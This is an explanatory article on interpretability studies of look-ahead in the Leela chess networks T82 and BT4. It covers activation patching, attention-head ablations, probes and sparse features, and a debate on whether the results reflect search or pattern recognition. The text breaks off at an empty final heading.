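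The architecture gives the third move's target square, h4, no special role in the intermediate layers. The input for h4 is the same on both boards, so any difference in its activations by layer 10 must have come from h6 through the attention heads. When the experimenters copy h4's activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, they replace what the network had computed about h4 with what it computes when the rook's path is blocked. The probability of moving the knight then falls, although the knight's own square still has its original activations at that point.

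Over all puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the researchers patched each of the other squares in turn, except the altered square and the 1st move's target, and averaged the largest effect from each puzzle. The average reduction was only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%. This method favours the other squares, since the largest effect can come from any of the 61 and from a different one in each puzzle. The difference would be hard to explain by saying that some squares just happen to matter in tactical positions.

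Patching the activations on the future square changes the network's output, which shows that the network relies on something stored there, but not what is stored. The activations on h4 might encode that a rook will give mate there, or only that the path from h4 to the king is clear, and patching replaces both at once. Jenner told Filan that the interventions are harder to tie to look-ahead than a probe trained to find future moves, but that their strength is showing an effect on the output.

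The effect also varies a good deal around the average. Even after the filtering, the intervention does nothing in some puzzles. The researchers looked at some of these by hand and could often think of a reason, but Jenner admits that explanations found after the fact may not convince anyone else. When the intervention does have an effect, it often reduces a move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%.

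### The missing reply

Patching the target square of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, has no unusual effect, though one might expect it to if T82 works through the line move by move. This can't be tested on the knight puzzle, because the knight and the pawn land on the same square. Jenner and colleagues therefore checked the puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares and found no unusual effect there either.

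They offer two possible reasons. First, the reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that storing it matters little. They chose puzzles whose replies even the weak network finds. Second, the opponent's best reply is the one that leaves the player worst off. A network that overlooked it would judge the 1st move by some other reply, which is no worse for the player, so the move would still look good.

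The second reason does not fit the knight puzzle very well. The pawn on h7 blocks the rook's path to the king until it captures on g6. Rook to h4 is mate only after that capture, so a network that works through this line has to take the reply into account somewhere. Cruz, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. Probes can recover the square of the opponent's move from the network's activations, even though patching that square has little direct effect. No experiment has shown whether or how the network uses this information. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not study it enough to include it in their paper.

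The researchers also do not know why the rook's starting square, d4, matters less than its target square, h4, even though the policy head uses both the source and target squares of a move. Cruz examined this further by taking puzzles with a sacrifice on the first move and grouping them by how their starting squares related to the other squares in the line. Patching the starting squares had a negligible effect in every group.

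### A single attention weight

By layer 12 the important information has largely moved from h4 to g6. To find out how it gets there, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. In the example, this is the weight from h4 to g6. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because it carries information about a later move to the square of an earlier one. The network does this in a single pass over one unchanging position, so "later" and "earlier" refer only to the order of moves in the line.

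To test whether the network depends on this channel, researchers set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. They then restored that weight and set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero. This did much less harm, so the effect can't come from general damage to the head.

This is the study's most precise evidence that the network uses future moves, because the test removes only a single attention weight. But in most of the puzzles, removing the weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must usually have other ways of getting the information to the 1st move's square, or not need it there. The test also doesn't show what information moves from h4 to g6.

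The direction of the channel fits at least two planning procedures. The network could begin with an attractive future move, such as mate on h4, and then search for a move that makes it possible. Or it could begin with candidates for the 1st move, work out a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to evaluate the candidates. Information about h4 would have to reach g6 in both cases. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between them.

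### What the rook would do on h4

The sacrifice makes sense only if a rook can reach h4 and would attack the king from there, so the network needs to represent both facts. Jenner and colleagues found "piece movement heads" that could supply the second. The attention patterns of these heads closely follow the legal moves of one kind of piece. In a knight head, for instance, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away.

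The researchers inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These make up more than a fifth of the network's heads and are spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers. The researchers saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left those out. Too few of the puzzles begin with a king move to study king heads. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and different heads seem to handle captures and ordinary moves. There are at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because a queen moves like both a rook and a bishop and the network combines the heads for those pieces.

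Piece movement heads also have uses that involve no look-ahead, such as working out which pieces are under attack now, so the experiment had to block their use for the future move specifically. For each puzzle, the researchers took the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move and blocked all information leaving that move's target square, except to the square the piece would come from. The network could then still use information about the move itself, but not about what the piece would do after it.

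In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting the channels out of h4 in all 29 rook heads, except the one from h4 to d4, which removes at most 29 × 63 = 1,827 weights. No rook stands on h4 in the starting position, so the information these heads carry from h4 along the rook's lines should matter mainly if a rook is going to be there. Jenner and colleagues use the puzzle to explain the method but did not include it in their measurements. They ran this experiment only on puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so that there were always later moves to work out.

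In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's channels in the heads for other kinds of pieces, or cutting a random square's channels, had little effect. The intervention therefore does much harm only when both the kind of piece and the square match the future move.

This experiment is also evidence that the network uses information about future moves, and it affects far more puzzles than the L12H12 experiment does. Part of the reason may be that it cuts many channels in many layers, which leaves the network fewer ways to compensate. But cutting so many channels at once does not show in which layer the network works out the consequences of the 3rd move, or whether the result then passes through L12H12. The study has found some of the parts that a look-ahead mechanism would need, but has not shown how they fit together. Many other heads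 may also be involved, including some that don't specialise in one kind of piece.

Another possibility is that the network has learned a pattern that spans several moves and includes the condition that a rook can use h4. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that recognising such a pattern would require the same information from the same squares.

### The effect on the estimated result

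All of these effects concern the policy head. In the NeurIPS version, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the value head's log odds of a win. The results were similar. Intervening on the 3rd move's target square again had an especially large effect in the middle layers, and ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. The only new finding was that L14H3, a head in layer 14, strongly affects the value head's output.

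The information on h4 affects both the score for knight to g6 and the network's estimate of White's chance of winning. If it affected only the move's score, it could be part of a tendency to play a certain move in a certain kind of position. The effect on the estimate adds some evidence that the information concerns what the line leads to, although a pattern that predicts both a move and a win would have the same effect. The two results are not independent, because the heads that produce the score and the estimate share the body of the network, where all of these mechanisms are.

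### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The interventions show that the future square matters, but not that the activations there identify the 3rd move, so Jenner and colleagues trained probes to test this. They had first considered looking for representations of whole future positions, like the representation of the current board that researchers found inside Othello-GPT, but it was hard to specify the probe's target. If several futures are plausible, the network might represent only the most likely one, a mixture of them, or a separate future for each candidate move, and a simple probe trained on the wrong target could miss the representation. Probing only for the 3rd move avoids much of this difficulty.

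They modelled the probe on L12H12. When the 1st move's square is the receiver, that head often picks out the 3rd move's square by comparing the two squares' vectors. A new set of weights with the same structure, trained for this purpose, might pick it out more reliably. Let h_y be the activations on square y after a given layer, and let t₁ and t₃ be the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The probe's probability that the 3rd move lands on y is

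Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [ (h_y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h_(t₁) + c ]

U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned bias. U turns the 768 numbers on square y into 32, and V does the same for the 1st move's square. The probe multiplies the two sets of 32 numbers term by term and adds the products to get one score for each of the 64 squares. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because each score is linear in the activations of either square when those of the other are held fixed.

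In the knight puzzle, the probe receives the 1st move's target, g6, which the experimenter takes from the network's own output. It scores each square on the board against g6 and is correct if h4 scores highest. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, starts from the predicted target and finds the square the piece will come from, here d4. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%.

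The probe's accuracy for the target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same probe reaches 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can learn something about the target square from the 1st move and the raw position, but far less than it learns from the trained network. Changing settings such as the number of dimensions in the probe made almost no difference to the result.

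The 92% figure also depends on the choice of puzzles. T82 solves all of them, and each has only one winning 3rd move and a reply that even the weak network finds. The figure therefore measures how well the 3rd move can be read from the network when only one such move wins.

The probe alone cannot establish that the network uses the information about future moves that it stores. Jenner told Filan that he would have been wary of any claim about mechanisms if the probe had been the only result. The obvious next step would be to edit the representation the probe found and see whether the network's choice of move changes to match. Such edits worked in Othello-GPT.

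Subtracting the probe's direction from T82's activations often makes the network play worse, but other changes to the activations do about as much harm, so the result is uninformative. The researchers also could not make the network choose a particular different move by adding a vector taken from the probe. The case for look-ahead therefore combines the probe results, which show that the activations identify the future move, with the intervention results, which show that the network relies on that move's square. No experiment has yet changed the represented 3rd move to another specific move and caused the 1st move to change accordingly.

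### Puzzles without a sacrifice

In about 17% of the filtered puzzles (some 3,800), the first two moves land on different squares. Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments separately on this group and on the rest. Most of the results follow the same pattern in both groups but are generally much weaker when the squares differ. For example, the 3rd move's target square and the matching piece movement heads still matter more than they would by chance.

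L12H12 is the exception. In puzzles with different squares, removing the single weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' targets does less harm than removing the other 4,095, whereas in the full dataset it does more. The head seems to do something else in these positions. Its role there is probably less important, because patching the whole head has a much smaller effect than in puzzles where the squares coincide.

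This group also helps in interpreting the main result, because the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares. In the knight puzzle, the knight moves to g6 and the pawn captures there, so the channel from h4 to g6 might link the 3rd move to the opponent's reply instead of to the player's own 1st move. In this group, removing the weight from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd's had even less effect than removing the one to the 1st's, and the researchers conclude that the 1st move's square is probably the one that matters. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because neither weight has much effect in this group, and L12H12 may work differently when the opponent captures.

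Cruz divided the same dataset into finer groups, based on which moves share a target square, and separated puzzles with exactly three moves from longer ones. He then patched each attention head for each group and found that the most important head depends on the group.

| Where the three moves land | Result of patching single heads |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd on one square, 3rd on another | L12H12 matters most and lowers the log odds by 0.73 |
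| All three on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 matter more than in the other groups |
| 2nd and 3rd on one square, 1st on another | No head has a strong effect |
| All on different squares | No head has a strong effect |

Within the first of these groups, removing the single weight in L12H12 also has a larger effect when the 3rd move is checkmate than when it is not. The knight puzzle has both features, a capture on the square of the 1st move and checkmate on the 3rd, so it illustrates the mechanism clearly but is not typical, even within a dataset chosen to show the mechanism.

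Cruz, who also extended the analysis to the 5th and 7th moves, found that the importance of the 3rd move's square varies in much the same way. Patching it has the strongest effect after a sacrifice, a moderate effect when all three moves land on different squares, and a weak effect when the player's 3rd move recaptures on the square of the 2nd. The network might depend less on the future square in recaptures because they are often easy to find from the current position, though the filter should have removed the easiest ones. When all three squares differ, the future square still matters even though no single head is important. The information may reach the 1st move through many heads at once, which patching one head at a time would miss.

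## How many moves ahead, and whether rival lines are compared

An average chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 27,000 (30³) possible three-move lines and 22 billion (30⁷) seven-move lines. T82 has 15 layers, so information can pass between squares only 15 times in succession. Each layer works on all 64 squares in parallel, but the network doesn't have room to store a full tree. After any layer it holds 49,152 numbers (768 for each of the 64 squares), which is fewer than two per three-move line.

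Engines also skip most of the tree. An engine that always tries the best move first can drop an alternative as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, so a seven-move search reaches about 840,000 final positions instead of 22 billion. A single pass through the network can examine far fewer positions than that, so any search inside it must be very narrow. For example, with three candidates for each of the player's moves and one reply to each, seven moves give only 3⁴ = 81 lines. That might be enough in tactical puzzles, where the opponent often has just one reasonable reply. In quieter positions, the network would first have to pick out the few moves worth following, which would itself take good pattern recognition.

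### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

The experiments on the knight puzzle follow one line for three moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz) follows lines beyond three moves and also tests positions with two competing lines.

Because the results depend so much on the kind of puzzle, Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares on which its moves land. The first square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. In the knight puzzle, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so the label is 112. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123. If the opponent replies on a new square and the player recaptures there, the label is 122.

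Longer lines are labeled the same way. In a puzzle labeled 11223, the opponent captures on the square where the player's move 1 landed, then on the square where the player's move 3 landed, and move 5 lands on a new square. The squares the pieces move from don't affect the labels.

Patching the 5th move's square gives the same ordering of puzzle types as patching the 3rd's:

| How the last three moves relate | 3 moves | 5 moves | Effect of patching the last move's square |
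|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures where the player just moved; the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player recaptures where the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

This suggests that T82 uses similar mechanisms for both moves. Experiments on single attention weights also support this. L12H12, the head that carries information to the 1st move's square from the 3rd's, also carries it there from the 5th's in 11223 puzzles and, more weakly, in 11234 puzzles. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters mainly in longer lines that do not end in mate.

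In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's. This looks like one link of a chain that runs backward along the line, but a head acts only once per forward pass, so a later head would have to carry the information onward. L13H3, one layer later, does carry information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's in these puzzles. Cruz did not test whether the two heads work in sequence. The rule also has exceptions, such as L12H12's behavior in 12344 puzzles.

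### The weak signal at the seventh move

For the 7th move, the player's fourth, Cruz collected a separate set of about 2,200 puzzles. Patching the 7th move's square has a small effect in most puzzle types. Recaptures still show the weakest effect, as in the table, but the other two kinds no longer differ from each other. In puzzles of type 1123456, probe accuracy falls with each further move, and at the 7th the probe does only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

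The choice of puzzles may account for some of the weakness. Long puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filters. The weak network could give the 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. T82 still had to find the first three moves, but not the later ones. It may therefore predict a different 7th move from the one in the Lichess database, and a probe trained on the database's move would then miss it. The paper's abstract refers to information about "board states up to seven moves ahead", but the probes and patches concern only the squares where moves land.

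As with the opponent's 2nd move, probes can find the 4th, although patching its square has no notable direct effect. In 12345 puzzles, the 4th move is harder to recover than the 5th. This is odd if the network builds the line one move at a time, because the player's 5th move answers the opponent's 4th. One possible explanation is that several replies allow the same 5th move, so the network can identify that move's square without identifying the reply. Another is that the 5th move's square stands out for reasons unrelated to the line.

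Another way to study how many moves ahead a network looks is to measure how well it plays. Lin and colleagues tested BT4, a newer and larger network, on Lichess puzzles with forced mates, using one forward pass per position.

| Puzzle | Moves in the line | BT4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 3 | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 70.7% |

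Accuracy declines steadily, with no sharp drop after seven moves. This doesn't prove that BT4 looks nine moves ahead, because a strong attacking move can be the correct first move of a long mate for reasons visible on the current board.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) trained the same BT4 network further through self-play. Without regularization, this improved the network's play on short mates but cut its score at depth five to 0.07 times the original. Tying its exploration of new moves to its original move probabilities largely preserved its performance on deep mates. The drop at depth five would occur if the network lost the later steps of a search procedure, but also if the new training overwrote long patterns it had stored.

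### Two lines in one position

To test whether T82 follows more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, T82 had to give a single reply at least 70%, and then a single follow-up at least 70%. Each puzzle therefore has two three-move lines, A and B, one of which is the principal variation.

To make the two lines separable, their 1st and 3rd moves had to land on four different squares. The principal variation also could not end in mate, because mates seem to involve separate mechanisms. The puzzle had to be hard for the weak network, and the reply easy for it to predict. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

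In these Lichess puzzles, where only one move wins, T82 does not clearly favor either the winning move or an inferior one. If it compares the outcomes of the two moves, the comparison has not produced a clear choice.

For each puzzle, Cruz chose an altered board that spoils both lines, then patched one square at a time. Patching the square of B's first move raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too. Cruz reports that damaging one line often makes the network pick the other, but the published plots show average changes in log odds, not how many choices changed. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the samples are small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four types plotted.

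Some of this shift follows from the softmax, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose A has 50%, B has 40% and all other moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's pre-softmax score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, B falls to about 20% and A rises to about 67%. A's log odds rise by 0.7 although its own score has not changed. A network that scored each move independently would show the same shift. To detect a comparison, an experimenter would need to measure the pre-softmax scores and check whether damage to B's line changes A's score.

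Line B's 3rd move lands on a square that line A does not use, yet damage there often shifts the balance from B toward A. T82 apparently holds information about the continuations of both lines during the same pass, and this information affects the choice. Internal search would require such use of information from both lines, which goes beyond look-ahead along a single line.

L12H12 seems to process the two lines separately. It carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's within each line but carries little between the lines, and Cruz describes the two as "processed independently". However, in a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, in which two different first moves each lead to mate in two, L12H12 also linked the 3rd move's square in one line to the 1st move's square in the other. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network evaluates several winning lines together. It could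 equally be a loss of precision when two very similar mates appear at once, and T82 did not always choose either mate in these unusual positions.

### Splitting BT4 into features

Lin and colleagues traced through the whole of BT4 whatever contributes to each candidate move, rather than starting with the squares of a known line.

Single neurons are poor units for this, because one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Lin and colleagues therefore trained substitutes for BT4's layers that break each computation into simpler parts, called features. For the feed-forward part of a layer, the substitute is a transcoder. It takes the vector x of one square and computes

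z = TopK(W_E x + b_E),  ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first step turns the square's 1,024 numbers into 16,384 features and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second step uses those 30 to compute ŷ, a reconstruction of the layer's output. Training brings ŷ as close as possible to the real output, so each feature has to capture something that recurs across positions.

For the attention part, they used a sparse attention module called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Each Lorsa feature has its own attention weights A_ij and carries a single number from square to square:

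z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j)

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square j to the feature's activation on square i. The terms can therefore show, for example, that a feature's activation on h7 comes mostly from the bishop on d3.

They named features by looking at the squares where each is most active, then tested some of the names against simple rules. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. Tactical features matched less well. Only 64.5% of the activations of one feature, named "checkmate target" for the player's queen or rook, met its rule, even though the rule only tests whether the piece could give check on that square. The names are useful shorthand, but they do not establish that BT4 represents the outcome of a line.

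To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove one feature's contribution at a time from the running network and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. They call the resulting graph the move's reasoning pathway.

The interventions act on BT4 itself, so the measured effects are those of the real network. But the features miss part of what it computes, so a pathway may leave out steps. The features account for at least 60% of the variance in each layer's output, and the fit is worst for attention in the middle layers.

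One of the traced positions is a mate in two with the same moves as the knight puzzle, and BT4 plays the sacrifice on g6. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, the future mating square, and a Lorsa feature in layer 14 passes information from h4 to g6. So a second network, examined by another method, also links the mating square to the sacrifice. The pathway also includes the fact that Black's pawn on h7 guards g6. This is a fact about the current board, but it also makes Black's reply possible, and patching the reply's square in T82 had shown no sign of that reply.

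### A mate in one at 28.8%

The main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7+, capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to fxg7+, a pawn capture with check, and 26.1% to Qxd7, a queen capture on the other side of the board.

Qxh7+ is mate because the bishop on d3 supports the queen and the knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from defending h7. Lin and colleagues intervened on features that correspond to these facts and on a feature for White's pawn on g2.

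| Intervention on BT4 | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.35% |
| Subtract the same three features at twice their strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for the rook's guard from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the feature for the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The rook intervention is the most convincing because it changes one specific fact. With h7 marked as defended, several features for a queen attack on h7 disappear, the "checkmate target" feature falls by 31.5%, and the move loses two-thirds of its probability. Each bishop feature matters less on its own, perhaps because similar features in several layers can substitute for one another. The fall to 0.7% is hard to interpret because subtracting a feature at twice its strength does more than remove it, and may push the network into a state that no real position produces.

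Removing the g2 feature has a much larger effect than either, and the paper's explanation does not account for most of it. The pawn on g2 protects White's queen on h3. Lin and colleagues propose that without the pawn the queen counts as unprotected, which makes queen moves more attractive. Removing the pawn feature does weaken a feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, Qxh7+ gained only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 from removing the pawn feature. Qxd7 is also a queen move, but it fell from 26.1% to 0.28% when the pawn feature was removed.

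The position is evidence against a simple account of internal search, in which the network examines the board after each legal move and recognises mate. Such a procedure would choose Qxh7+ wherever the g2 pawn stood, because no outcome is better than mate. In this position, BT4's features for the mate compete with features that have no bearing on whether the mate works. BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one, so this failure is rare and may not show how the network usually succeeds.

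### Separate pathways for rival moves

To test whether this generalises, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of the two most probable moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and computed the path overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Path overlap | Features in common, out of 100 |
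|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident: the top two moves differ by at least 80 points | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Confused: they differ by at most 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Features drawn at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Two further measures track how much removing an earlier feature changes a later one. Path cohesion is the average change when both features belong to the same pathway, and path coupling is the average change when they belong to the pathways of different moves. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%, and cohesion also exceeds coupling in all the other sets. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about its candidate moves in parallel.

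The results from confident positions are the most striking but also the least reliable. If the top two moves differ by at least 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%, and in many positions far less. A feature's influence on so small a probability is hard to measure. Lin and colleagues mostly analyse moves above 25%, because noise affects them less. Some of the separation in confident positions may therefore come from an unreliable list of features for the second move. Confused positions mostly avoid this problem because the two moves have similar probabilities, and the overlap there is still low, at 8.39%.

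The pathways also narrow toward the end of the network. Across 1,000 random positions, the share of feature effects on the chosen move's source and target squares rises from layer to layer and approaches 100% by layer 14. This has to happen because the policy head reads only those two squares. The computations for two moves with different source and target squares must therefore end on different squares, which would favor keeping them separate in earlier layers too.

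### Comparing outcomes or adding up scores

We would expect separate pathways in a network that scores moves in parallel and never compares lines, but also in many kinds of search. A search program can evaluate each line by itself and compare the scores only at the end, when it picks the highest. In a policy network, the softmax and the choice of the most probable move can do that last step. Low coupling therefore doesn't rule out search, but it does make it less likely that BT4 compares rival lines in its middle layers.

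The output layer in effect compares outcomes if a move's score reflects the result of the line that follows it, but not if the score adds up features such as a check, an undefended square or a familiar kind of sacrifice. Networks do score moves partly by such features. A LessWrong post, *fork around and find out part 3*, examines a head in Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. Earlier experiments had identified the head as a detector of knight forks. Better-chosen test positions showed that it grades knight moves by how much they threaten, without following any line, and that it mainly suppresses pointless ones.

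The choice of 2nd and 3rd moves is a better test of whether the network compares lines, because the network outputs no probabilities for those moves and its output layer therefore cannot choose them. If the network evaluates a 1st move by search, it must select, somewhere before the output layer, the opponent's reply that is worst for the player and the player's best follow-up.

The value head allows a similar test, since it gives one estimate for the whole position rather than a score for each move. In his interview with Filan, Jenner described an unpublished trial on a few positions in which two different first moves start a winning attack. The network's estimate stayed high when the team intervened on one of the moves, but intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner thought this suggested a logical "or" or a maximum, in which either move is enough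 to win. His team tried it only briefly because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically.

A simple sum could give the same result if the effect was measured in probabilities. Suppose the network starts with log odds of zero and adds 4 for each winning move. Its estimated chance of winning is 99.97% with both moves, 98.2% with one and 50% with neither. Removing one move hardly changes the estimate, while removing both cuts it by about half, although the network has only added two numbers. Repeating the experiment with the effect measured in log odds would help to separate the two explanations.

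In ten puzzles where the first two moves are the same but the player then has two ways to give mate, Cruz found something closer to adding the effects of the two lines. In the clearest case, attention head L12H12 carried information from both mating squares, and both contributions slightly favoured the first move. A search that had established one forced mate would gain nothing from a second, but a network unsure of each mate could, so this result is not decisive either.

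A model can write out lines of play without basing its choice on where they lead. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a move. The researchers deleted the passages about the chosen move, restored some of them, and ran the model again. With only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences restored, the model changed its choice in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases, close to the rate in controls. Restoring the deeper passages lowered this by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the deep lines made almost no difference to what the models played. The result is not direct evidence about Leela, whose lines are not in text, but it shows why finding several lines inside a network is not enough to establish that the network chooses by comparing them.

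Another sign of search is that a network plays better when given more computing time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, so it applies the same layers repeatedly. Many of its channels represent the direction in which it will later move. Earlier work found that it solved 4.7% more puzzles when it received the first position ten times before making a move. A procedure that extends a plan step by step would benefit from extra time in this way. T82 and BT4 always apply their 15 layers just once, so researchers cannot test whether more computing time would improve their play.

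## Whether recognising patterns could explain the same results

A network could pass most of the tests described so far without working through any moves, if it had learned to recognise the positions in which a particular combination works. The commenter p.b. raised this objection under the 2024 post by Jenner and colleagues. People do something similar. In a blitz game, p.b. would play the knight sacrifice on g6 instantly, after checking that its conditions hold but without calculating the line.

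### One sacrifice, two procedures

A network could learn this sacrifice, and the rook's mate on h4 that follows, as a pattern. It could start from the crude rule that knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. When a sacrifice that fits the rule fails, training would add a condition. For example, the mate doesn't work if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. After enough examples, the network would have a long list of such conditions and could check them all at once on the current board. p.b. calls this a multi-move pattern.

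A network that calculates would not need such a list. It would place the knight on g6 in some internal version of the board, find that Black's only reply is the pawn capture, update the board, put the rook on h4 and look for a legal reply. If there is none, the line ends in mate. With a bishop on d2, this procedure would find the block on h6 even if no training position contained one.

Both procedures depend on whether a rook can reach h4, whether it would be safe there and whether it would attack the king. For this reason, p.b. thinks the methods of the 2024 study can't distinguish the two, even in principle. On this view, a network that gets the move right must contain the information about h4 under either procedure, and the open question is which procedure produced it.

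| Test | If the network stores patterns | If the network calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the 3rd move's square | The 1st move loses probability, because a condition of the pattern no longer holds | The 1st move loses probability, because the line no longer ends well |
| Probing for the 3rd move | Works when the pattern singles out one square | Works when the network has followed the line that far |
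| Rare or odd positions | The network fails when the deciding detail was rare in training | The network succeeds if each single step is familiar |
| Longer lines | Accuracy depends on how common the combination is | Accuracy depends on how forced the line is and how many steps fit into one pass |

Most of the evidence from inside Leela comes from patching and probing, which give nearly the same result whether the network looks ahead or recognises patterns. Long lines look more promising for telling the two apart, because almost every deep combination is new, so a network can't have stored it. But one pass through 15 layers also limits how far a network could calculate. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports a weak signal at the 7th move, which is compatible with either explanation.

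### What a probe can pick up

In the knight puzzle, h4 stands out even without calculation, because the rook on d4 can reach it in one move and it lies on the same file as the black king. If the network estimates the king's exposure by marking every square from which a rook could attack along the king's file, a probe trained to find the 3rd move could learn to read that mark. The probe would be right whenever the 3rd move is to the marked square, which should happen often in puzzles chosen for their tactics.

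The random-network control doesn't rule out pattern recognition. It shows that the trained network computed something a simple probe can't extract from the raw board. But an untrained network computes neither threats nor lines of play, so the comparison can't show which of these the probe is detecting in the trained network. A stricter control would train the same probe on a list of current threats, such as every square each piece could reach and attack from. Another would use pairs of positions with the same visible threats but different third moves.

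BT4, the newer Leela network, has features of this kind. Lin and colleagues describe one for squares on which an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. That description fits 98.3% of the feature's activations. Although the feature concerns moves that have not been played, it is a property of the present position. Another feature, for squares where the enemy queen threatens mate, appears as early as the second layer, so the network can do little calculation before it. This label is less certain, because it fits only 67% of the feature's activations.

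The mate-threat feature is also active in only 10% of the cases that satisfy its rule. Lin and colleagues think such features are more specific than the rules written to describe them. We would expect this if the network had learned a large number of specialised patterns. However, methods that split a network into sparse features tend to produce narrow ones anyway, so I would not put much weight on the 10% figure.

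Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes because they show that the network uses the information it stores on h4. The experiment on piece movement heads is the hardest to explain by pattern recognition, since it blocked only information about what a rook would do from a square where no rook stands. p.b. accepts that the network has general circuits for working out which squares a piece can reach, but objects that these circuits do not form a general procedure. If no training position showed a bishop blocking the mate on h6, a circuit that detects the bishop's path to h6 would not make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice, because training never connected the two.

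### How general is the pattern?

Jenner answered that he sees no sharp line between the two accounts. A network could learn the sacrifice for exactly these squares, or a version that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. Or it could learn that the pawn on h7 is "effectively pinned" and so doesn't really protect g6, which would also apply when some other piece captures there. Each rule is more general than the last, and Jenner thinks such steps could fill the whole range from simple patterns to general algorithms.

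He made the same point about the bishop's block. A network trained on one example might handle only a rook on h4, any rook mate on the h-file, all rook mates, mates by bishops too, or even a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. He places Leela somewhere in the middle of this range, mainly because the same attention heads seem to be used for future moves in a broad range of positions. This is evidence against a network with a separate memory for each tactic, but it is weaker than it first appeared because later work found that which head matters most depends on where the moves land.

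p.b. replied that the objection needs no sharp line, only a region of the range that is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the published results. For p.b., breadth is also the wrong measure. Looking ahead means playing the moves out and inspecting what results, which gives near certainty even about a mating combination that nobody has seen before.

In a later exchange, p.b. proposed that a network moving toward search should reach a point where it begins to discard stored knowledge, because a pattern recogniser improves by storing more knowledge while a search algorithm needs less of it. Small networks trained on toy tasks do this when they switch from memorising examples to using a general rule. Jenner doubted that such a point exists on the range he had in mind, from a look-up table to brute-force search without heuristics. But he also expected most of Leela's parameters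 to store knowledge and patterns, and by then the two disagreed more about terminology than about Leela itself.

### Composed problems and the missing jump in confidence

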